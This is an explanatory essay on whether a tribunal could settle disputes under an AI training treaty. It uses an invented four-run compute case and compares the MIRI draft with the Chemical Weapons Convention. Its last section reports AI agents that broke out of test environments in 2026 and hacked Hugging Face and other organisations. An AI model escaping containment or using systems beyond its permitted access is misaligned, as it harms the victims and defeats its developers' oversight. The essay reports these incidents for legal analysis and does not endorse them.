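# Whether a tribunal could tell permitted from prohibited AI training runs

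## The question and an example case

An AI training treaty would be an agreement between states to limit which AI models they train or let companies on their territory train. Training is the computation that gives a model its abilities. The usual proposal is to cap the amount of that computation, because large-scale training needs thousands of costly chips, which inspectors can find and count more easily than data or software. No such treaty is in force, but detailed drafts exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so we call their text the "MIRI draft".

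Under any treaty that prohibits some AI training runs, one state would sooner or later accuse another of a prohibited run, and the accused state would deny it. A tribunal would then have to find out what had happened on the chips. The tribunal could be a court, a panel of arbitrators or a council of member states, as long as it hears both sides and rules on the facts. Whether it could tell a permitted run from a prohibited one is an open question, since no tribunal has ever had to try.

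### The example case

In an invented dispute, states A and B both belong to a treaty that forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. FLOP are floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The ceiling applies to the total number of operations in a run, not the number per second.

State A declares four training runs at four sites. Each used 1,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, for about 12 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format most common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and A's chips averaged 40% of their top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the size of each run was:

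1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 12 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4×10^23 FLOP

That is less than half the limit. Four such runs together come to 1.6×10^24 FLOP, which is 60% above it.

A says it trained four separate scientific models. B says the four runs were parts of a single run that produced one model. B relies on electricity data from the four sites and a whistleblower's account. A holds the logs, which are the records that training software writes as it runs. The example leaves open whether the four runs happened at the same time or one after another, because a treaty might treat the two situations differently.

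The two states agree on nearly all the arithmetic. A's own declaration gives the chips, the days and the four totals, and the states dispute only whether the runs are linked. Two runs together make 8×10^23 FLOP, which the treaty allows, and three make 1.2×10^24, which it forbids. B therefore wins if it can link any three of the four runs, though three runs exceed the limit by little enough that measurement errors matter.

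The disputed model would be small by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. The ceiling is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same computation each year. The hardware would still be expensive. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone at each of A's sites would be worth about $31 million.

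Under the MIRI draft, runs of this size would be monitored. The developer would have to report its code, data and estimated FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run. The example case assumes weaker oversight, in which A declared its runs but no outsider monitored them.

### What a training run does and what it leaves behind

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions. The parameters usually start out random, and training adjusts them. For a language model, the chips compute the model's prediction for each next word or piece of a word in a batch of text, and compare the predictions with the real text. They then work out which small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, make all those changes at once, and move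 on to the next batch. After many thousands of these steps, the parameters have reached useful values, called weights. The weights are the trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. A model of proteins or the weather is trained in much the same way on different data.

A thousand chips can work on one model because each takes a share of the calculation and they constantly exchange results. The chips normally sit in one building, joined by very fast cables. Developers can also spread a run over distant sites if the sites exchange results less often, though this makes the run less efficient. B's accusation could therefore be true in two ways. The four sites could have worked in parallel on one set of weights, or the first site could have trained for 12 days and sent its weights to the second to continue the training, and so on to the fourth.

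The second way depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments during training. Developers save them regularly so that a chip failure doesn't force them to restart a long run from the beginning. A run can resume from a checkpoint on the same machines or on others in another country. A finished run may leave dozens of checkpoints, or only the last one if the developer deletes the rest to save space.

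Training also comes in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of data. Post-training is any training after that. It changes the same weights, for instance to make the model follow instructions, solve mathematical problems by trial and error, or refuse dangerous requests. If A's first run was pre-training and the other three were post-training on its result, A might count four runs and B only one, both in good faith.

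Distillation makes the line even harder to draw. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, for example on a million of its answers. The new model picks up much of the existing model's ability without copying any of its weights. Three of A's models could have produced training data for the fourth. A comparison of the weights might then show no common ancestor, even though the fourth model had benefited from the computation spent on the other three.

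A holds most of the evidence that could settle the dispute: the weights, checkpoints, logs, data and code. Outsiders can see electricity use and perhaps some network traffic, and they can learn whatever employees choose to tell them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that even a tamper-detecting power meter installed next to the chips cannot verify what the chips are computing. B's electricity data can support the claim that four sites were busy for 12 days each, which A admits, but the data cannot by themselves show whether A trained one model or four.

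A tribunal also cannot tell what a model is for by inspecting its weights. The weights are a long list of numbers, and Scher and colleagues describe the workings behind them as effectively opaque to human observers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise considers present techniques inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to another party. But it thinks inspectors could now or soon verify facts outside the model, including the amount of computing power, its location, its division between training and everyday use, and the origin of the training data. B needs a fact of that sort, such as a transfer of weights between sites or a data set that all four runs had in common.

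### How a tribunal deals with facts

A tribunal has rules for deciding a case when the facts remain uncertain. The first is the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a question open. International courts generally place it on whichever party asserts a fact. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, applied that rule in 2010 in the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, and added that the other party should still cooperate by supplying evidence it holds. B asserts that the four runs were a single run, so B must prove it, even though A has the logs. If the treaty made an exception for scientific models and A relied on it, A would normally have to prove that its models qualified. The treaty's drafters can assign the burden differently.

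The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts in many countries ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts in the English-speaking world require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some proceedings use a middle standard of clear and convincing evidence. If the judges think it 70% likely that A trained a single model, B wins under the civil standard but loses under the criminal one. The International Court of Justice has no fixed standard, but in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. States that signed a training treaty because they feared a catastrophe would regard a breach as extremely grave, which under that precedent argues for a demanding standard. But the risk of catastrophe also makes it very dangerous to clear a state that did cheat, which is a reason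 to accept weaker proof.

Detecting a breach is a different task from proving it to a third party. B detects a breach when its own officials are convinced, and they can rely on secret intelligence, sources they have known for years, and their own impressions of A's government. To prove the breach, B has to persuade people who have none of this, while A challenges each piece of evidence. B may have to withhold some of its best evidence, because showing how it measured a site's electricity use could help A hide the next site. The whistleblower poses a similar difficulty. The MIRI draft would require the treaty's technical body to keep the identities of anonymous sources secret, and few people would come forward otherwise. But judges give less weight to a witness whom the accused cannot question.

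How much this gap matters depends on what a state may do before it has proved anything. MIRI says its draft would let states act against anyone on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, first with measures such as trade restrictions and in the extreme case with force. Elsewhere, the draft provides for penalties once the treaty's governing council has confirmed a violation. Under such rules, B might lawfully act against A's sites based on detection alone, even if a ruling on the four runs came later or never.

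### The state of international talks

As of early December 2026, states are discussing AI risks but are not known to be negotiating limits on training. The most important talks are between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). However, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese accounts appear to match on both points (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

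The next round was due in November, when both presidents attended the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump promised in his speech there to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting with Putin*. ABC News' *Xi projects China's global influence after hosting Trump and Putin at APEC* (2026) quoted Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who did not know whether the officials responsible for the AI dialogue had met in Shenzhen but still saw AI as the one area where the two countries had made some progress. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, which concern the use of AI in war and not its training, closed the same week with a decision to keep talking but no firm commitment.

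Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI sketches a path towards the agreement in which communication channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come early, and binding limits come only after the two countries have jointly tested verification methods. The channel agreed in September resembles one of those early steps.

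### Questions that the example case raises

- Which body could hear B's complaint, and could A stop the case by refusing to take part?
- Does the treaty forbid runs of a certain size, models with certain abilities, or certain purposes? A's claim that its models are scientific may be a complete defence or beside the point.
- How accurate is the figure of 4×10^23 FLOP, given that the 40% utilisation comes from A?
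- What makes several runs one: shared weights, shared data, distillation, or a common plan?
- Could A have altered its logs or written them afterwards, and how would anyone know?
- How can judges examine records that contain A's trade secrets, or evidence that would expose B's sources?
- If A refuses to hand over the logs, may the tribunal hold the refusal against it?
- If the treaty turns on what a model can do, what happens when the experts for A and B test the same model and reach opposite results?
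- If the ruling comes a year after the training has ended, and copies of the weights may be anywhere, what is left for the tribunal to order?

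## Which body would rule, and how a case would reach it

Under the MIRI draft, B would take its complaint to a political body and not to a court. This body, the Executive Council, governs the whole agreement and begins with two members, the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body monitors chips and training runs. Article XI of the draft lays down the path from a complaint to a penalty:

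1. B notifies A of its concern and informs the Council and the Director-General, who heads the technical body. Any member state may do this, and an ambiguous situation is reason enough.
2. A acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides "clarification" within five days.
3. If the answer does not settle the matter, B may ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares the relevant information it holds. It may also have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. B can request a challenge inspection too, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site.
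4. The Council determines whether A violated the agreement.
5. If A did, the Council can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make A give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the deadlines bind only the accused state. The Council has no deadline for ruling, so B could have A's answer on the fifth day and still be waiting for a finding months later. Article XI also leaves open what a clarification must contain, so A could meet the deadline by sending back its original declaration. The article has no rules on hearings, the standard of proof or published reasons.

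### Whether an accused member could block the case

If A is one of the Council's two members, it can block a challenge inspection, because Article X requires a consensus of the Council for every such inspection. Even after a consensus, A and B would both have to approve the inspectors.

It is less clear from the text whether A could block a finding. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council but does not define the word. A finding might count as proactive, since penalties follow from it, or as a mere response to B's complaint. The article adds that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", which fits a change of policy better than a verdict. The second reading hardly helps B, though, because the draft has no other voting rule for the Council, and even a majority vote would need both A and B.

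The draft also doesn't require an accused member to abstain. Requiring abstention would work badly in a council of two, because if China accused the United States, China alone would judge its own accusation.

If A is a third state, it has no vote, and the Council can rule against it once the United States and China agree. An ally on the Council could still protect A by blocking the ruling. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and each would gain the same power to block.

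The concentration of power is deliberate. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries, and that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security. Both countries also have protections that don't depend on a finding. Each runs its own verification programme, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, and either can stop a monitored run before it starts by withholding approval. Nobody monitored A's runs, so B couldn't have stopped them this way. It would need a finding, which A could probably block as a Council member.

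A different version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, removes this veto. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. The treaty's 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection or make most other decisions. An accused member could vote against an inspection, but would need seven allies to block it if all 15 members voted. The United States and China would have to accept that other states could send inspectors into their data centres against their will.

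### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

Scher and colleagues based Article XI on three articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention divides responsibilities among three bodies, while the MIRI draft gives them mostly to one. A Technical Secretariat of international staff inspects sites and reports facts. An Executive Council of 41 elected states considers suspected breaches. The Conference, in which every member state has a vote, decides on penalties.

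Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has ten days to answer, twice as long as in the MIRI draft. But it must supply enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how the information does so. If the accuser remains unsatisfied, the Council may ask for a group of experts to examine all available data and write a factual report. After 60 days without a solution, the accuser can seek a special session of the Conference.

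The largest difference concerns challenge inspections. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Stopping it requires three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. In the MIRI draft, one opponent on the Council can prevent an inspection.

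*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the Council, or 28 votes, for decisions of substance. An accused member may vote on a finding about itself, but it cannot block the finding alone. In practice, the Council has generally decided by consensus, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, which administers the convention.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers penalties. The Conference may suspend a state's rights on the Council's recommendation, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the United Nations. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the Council can recommend sanctions, but the convention gives that power to the Conference. The difference matters when an accused state has a powerful ally. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators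 had blamed its air force for chemical attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, voted against the decision but had no veto.

### Why a court needs the consent of both states

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows two states to refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice "by mutual consent". Article XI of the MIRI draft omits this step and names no court.

Consent is necessary because international law treats states as equals with no government above them. A national court can summon a citizen because the state has authority over everyone on its territory, but the International Court of Justice has only the authority that states give it. States give it authority in three main ways: they agree to submit an existing dispute, make a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance, or join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes under that treaty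 to the Court. The *Pulp Mills* and Bosnian genocide cases both reached the Court through treaty clauses.

General declarations would not help in a dispute between the United States and China. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels, and China has none. An agreement made after the accusation is also unlikely, since A would have little reason to submit to a court that might rule against it. A clause in the training treaty is more promising, because states would accept it before they knew who would accuse whom. But they might join the treaty and opt out of the clause, as the United States and China both did with the Genocide Convention.

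Once A has consented, it can't stop the case by staying away. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case in 1985, and the Court ruled against it the next year. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea under the UN's law of the sea convention. Members of the convention accept binding procedures when they join, so the case went ahead without China. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China rejected the award. A's absence would still hurt B, because the tribunal wouldn't have A's logs.

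The Chemical Weapons Convention has one more route to the Court that does not require the accused state's consent. The Council or the Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises the request. An equivalent clause in a training treaty would let the Court say whether a run that continues on a second site's chips is still the same run. The opinion would not bind A or establish whether A had moved any weights.

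### Technical bodies, arbitration and an AI tribunal

The advisory route suggests that a technical secretariat could find the facts and a court could apply the treaty to them. Engineers with access to the sites could establish whether weights travelled from A's first site to its second. The court would then decide the legal question of whether the two runs count as one, and judges would not have to work out alone what a log file proves.

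Daley (2026) describes a version of the first half in *Proving the Negative*. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an American-Chinese treaty under which large runs are lawful only if the developer declares them and allows monitoring. A jointly controlled secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they didn't match. The two states would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. Daley does not add a court. He warns that even a perfect cryptographic protocol cannot determine whom the states should trust to judge ambiguous evidence.

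A secretariat would also have to recruit people able to do the work. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that an international AI institution may attract better staff if it does inspiring research as well as policing.

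In arbitration, the case would go to a panel instead of a standing court, usually with three or five members whom the two states help choose. The states could appoint a chip engineer alongside lawyers and agree that the panel will hear secret evidence in private. But arbitration requires both states' consent, as a court case does, and an unwilling state can delay the choice of arbitrators unless the treaty lets an outsider appoint them.

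*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Under Article XII of the draft treaty, states in dispute would have to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. The article refers to a list in the UN Charter that includes arbitration and courts, but B could not force A to accept either. Members would also promise to negotiate the creation of a verification agency, so the treaty could enter into force without one. They would report suspected developers of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other states have vetoes.

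Some proposals do include a separate body for disputes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists an "adjudication mechanism" alongside a political council, a scientific commission and a monitoring agency, which would separate judging from politics. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) considers ordinary courts or an adjudication body inside a specialised AI agency. It favours neither outright, but notes that such cases may cross borders and need substantial expertise, which an agency could supply. It also warns that a harmful AI system might influence the people who judge it, a problem that older treaties never had.

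The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which AI development would pause once government AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. That determination would concern the state of the technology in general, so B would still need someone to decide what A had done at four particular sites.

### What earlier treaties provided for

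Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an international institution in 4.9%. In treaties with more than two members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The researchers infer that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, partly because a state that loses a case would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

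The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since even the larger treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. The figures also cover only what treaties provided for, so they don't show which inspectors caught more cheating. The MIRI draft mixes the two models, since its membership is meant to be worldwide but it relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors.

The database has ten clauses that protect satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 come from treaties between two states. The MIRI draft would include both rules in a treaty with many members. They would help B if its electricity data came from satellites or sensors, because A could not lawfully hide the sites from them.

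A right to demand an inspection has little effect if states are afraid to use it. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request one when a great power backs the suspect. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in monitored computing would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. This would get inspectors to A's sites, but someone would still have to rule on what they found.

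### The case for a council and the case for judges

A council can meet within days, whereas court cases between states often take years. If its members include the United States and China, its rulings have those countries' economic and military power behind them. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that many international bodies have no direct powers of enforcement. A council can also use secret evidence more easily than a court can. B might show two governments an intercepted message that it would never submit to a court. The MIRI draft lets the Council share sensitive information with selected states in closed sessions.

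These advantages shrink when the accused state sits on the council, because the council's power then works in that state's favour and its speed is no use if the members never agree. Secrecy is a danger when the accused is an outsider. Article XI gives A no right to see the evidence against it, so the two powers could punish A without letting it show that B had misread the electricity data.

Judges have to give reasons. If they held that three of A's runs counted as one because they shared weights, developers everywhere would learn where the line was, and later judges would have to follow the ruling or explain why not. Judges also do not take orders from the parties. But the next violator could learn from detailed reasons which traces to remove, though a court can keep part of a judgment secret. Judges also cannot enforce their judgments. If a state ignores a judgment of the International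 Court of Justice, the winner can turn only to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution on the Nicaragua judgment in 1986.

A body without judges can also be independent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors and other staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to influence them. The MIRI draft lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions. If the draft removed that veto and required the technical body to publish its factual findings, the body could put B's evidence on record even if the Council never ruled.

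## What a treaty could prohibit: compute, capability or purpose

The wording of the prohibition determines what B has to prove. If the treaty limits compute, the amount of computation used in training, B must prove how much A used. If it limits capability, B must show what A's model can do. If it restricts purpose, B must show what A meant to do with the model. The same four runs could be lawful under one of these rules and unlawful under another.

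### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft relies mainly on compute. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based methods (the step-by-step adjustments described earlier) or other kinds of search and learning. Scher and colleagues include pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and self-play, as well as large searches for the best training settings if these update parameters. Running a finished model doesn't count, however much computation it takes, because the parameters stay fixed.

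Article IV then sorts training runs by size:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer can train without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to get this far.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the rules on reporting and approval described earlier apply. The technical body may also pause the run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits the run.
- For post-training, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP.

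In the example case, B has to link three runs because only the 10^24 limit applies. The draft's other limits would make B's task much easier. Each of A's runs was 40 times the size that requires approval, so if A had trained without approval, B could prove a breach from A's own declaration.

The post-training limit would help B almost as much. Suppose A's second run refined the finished model from the first. That run would then count as 4×10^23 FLOP of post-training, four times the limit, and B would need to prove only that one link between the runs. A's best reply would be that the two runs were a single pre-training run of 8×10^23 FLOP, which the draft allows with approval, so the two states would have swapped positions on whether the runs belong together.

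That reversal depends on how judges read the limit. Article IV covers "any" post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that they intend it for models built before the agreement. Many of those took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and their weights are already public, so the limit is meant to stop developers from improving them much. International courts start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words and turn to the drafting history mainly when the words are unclear. The draft's definitions mention older models only as an example, so B would have the better argument.

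Runs above 10^22 FLOP must also use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. B could therefore prove a violation by showing that A used one unapproved method, even in a run of modest size, and the proof would come from A's code instead of a count of operations. But judges would have to decide when a modified method becomes a new one, and developers adjust their methods constantly. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small modifications before each run, which would prevent some of these disputes.

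The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exempt run can exceed 10^24 FLOP under oversight, but any Council member can veto the exemption. A's claim that it trained scientific models is therefore not a defence on its own. A would need an exemption, and the list does not include science in general, though a protein model might count as medical technology.

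The alternative version of the treaty, with the 15-member Council, treats A differently. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, an exemption needs a two-thirds majority of the Council, and there is no whitelist. If a state reports a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. A could then defend each of its runs by proving that it had sent a report and received no response.

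### Why the draft limits compute

Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. By the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model may be impossible to contain, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, so a state knows in advance whether the run is lawful, and inspectors can stop an unlawful one in time. Compute is also a rough indicator of capability.

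Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vague words. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty's history is less encouraging than they suggest, because both countries knew the limit but couldn't agree on whether particular tests had exceeded it. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and American seismologists disagreed about the evidence, because an explosion of a given size produces stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on the rock. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on ways to measure large tests on site.

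A more basic objection is that the link between compute and capability loosens over time. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as algorithms and data improve. If that rate continued for two years after the treaty took effect, one of A's runs would achieve what had once required nine times as much computation:

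4×10^23 FLOP × 3 × 3 = 3.6×10^24 FLOP

To hold capability constant, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 10^24 to about 1.1×10^23 FLOP over the same two years, and each of A's four runs would then be illegal by itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

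Training for reasoning further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning after pre-training to make models work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers understand much less about how computation at this stage improves ability than they do for pre-training. A reasoning model also does extra computation every time it answers a question. The draft's post-training limit restricts the reinforcement learning, but none of its limits cover the extra computation during answering, because that doesn't change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues concede that such developments could undermine their agreement if states wait too long to adopt it.

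To stop algorithms from improving, the draft bans research that would make AI more capable, and the whitelist should keep new methods out of monitored runs. If both work, training with 10^24 FLOP will produce roughly the same ability in later years as at the start. But the compute limit then depends on the research ban, which is much harder to verify because a new algorithm may be a few pages of code. The institute admits that its thresholds are a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if some people do research in secret.

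### Limits on capability

The draft also contains a capability rule. Article I forbids states from developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No tribunal could test a model for that, and A could always reply that its model did not meet the definition. To avoid this problem, the draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

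Other proposals name narrower abilities. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed red lines for AI. These included that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. A tribunal could apply such rules more easily, because testers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. It would still have to decide how large a loss is serious and how often a model must succeed to count as "able".

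The European Union's AI Act uses a relative standard. It places extra duties on developers of models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A relative standard keeps up with technical progress, but it would work badly for a prohibition because a model that the treaty forbade in January could be ordinary by December.

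Most of the argument between A and B would not matter under a capability limit. If any one of A's four models had a forbidden ability, A would be in breach even though that model's training run used only 4×10^23 FLOP. If none did, A would comply even if it had used 1.6×10^24 FLOP on a single model. B would need access to the models, and it would need experts who could bring out all their abilities.

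A might also have broken the rule by accident. In international law a state can generally be responsible for a breach it did not intend, unless the rule requires intent. A could therefore train a model in good faith, discover a forbidden ability in its own tests, and have been in breach since the model was created. Such a rule would give states a reason not to test their models thoroughly. A treaty could soften this by letting a state avoid penalties if it reports the ability at once and deletes the weights under supervision.

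### Rules about purpose

The best-known purpose rule in arms control is the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water and was one of the first chemical weapons of the First World War. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities of chemicals must also be consistent with that purpose.

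The criterion covers chemicals that nobody thought to list. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the convention's lists did not include Novichoks. The attack still violated the convention, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a new training method that needed so little computation that a compute limit would miss it.

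The condition about types and quantities makes the criterion easier to apply, because inspectors don't have to rely only on a state's word. A laboratory may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but that purpose can't explain a stock of many tonnes. For AI, the corresponding evidence would be the training data and the size of the run. If A says it trained a protein model, the data should be mostly protein sequences. Huge amounts of general text and computer code would suggest that the run had another purpose.

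The size of the run would be less useful to a tribunal. The American company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, so even a single run as large as the one B alleges could plausibly be for scientific research. A drawback of a pure compute limit is that it would have prohibited ESM3 unless its developer obtained an exemption.

Purpose rules are also weaker for models than for chemicals, because running a model does not use it up. A state that turns a pesticide ingredient into a weapon has to divert it from the factory, which may leave a gap in the accounts. The same model can serve both research and an arms programme, and a protein model that helps to design medicines may also help to design toxins. The tribunal could judge only what A planned when it trained the model, and the evidence for that would be in A's budgets, staff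 lists and internal messages.

Drafters can decide how much a mixed purpose matters. Scher and colleagues quote the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, whether that is their "sole combat function" or one of several. A state cannot escape that ban by giving the laser a second function. If a treaty banned training models for cyberattack in the same way, B would need to prove only that attack was one of A's aims. Likewise, an exemption for models that serve only science would not apply if A had any other aim.

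### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The AI Act has an exemption of roughly this kind, and European regulators may soon have to decide how far it reaches. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents and gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

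Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* could protect the companies:

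- Paragraph 6 exempts models that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions".

Only the first is strictly a rule about purpose. The second depends on how far development has progressed, and it may matter more here, because both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers argued in October that the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. The Commission takes a wider view of its powers, and told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on developers of advanced models apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not reached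 a consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, and its main concepts concern products that companies put on the market or into service.

Paragraph 8 fits an escaped agent poorly. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test outside the laboratory that is meant to gather data. Although the agents acted on real systems, the companies can reply that they never meant to test anything on Hugging Face or the other victims. Stanciuc reports another theory from people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, whatever they had intended.

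Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that it may, and quotes an OpenAI technical report which found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act generally does not cover purely internal models unless they are essential for a product or service or affect the rights of individuals. A break-in that exposed personal data might meet the second condition.

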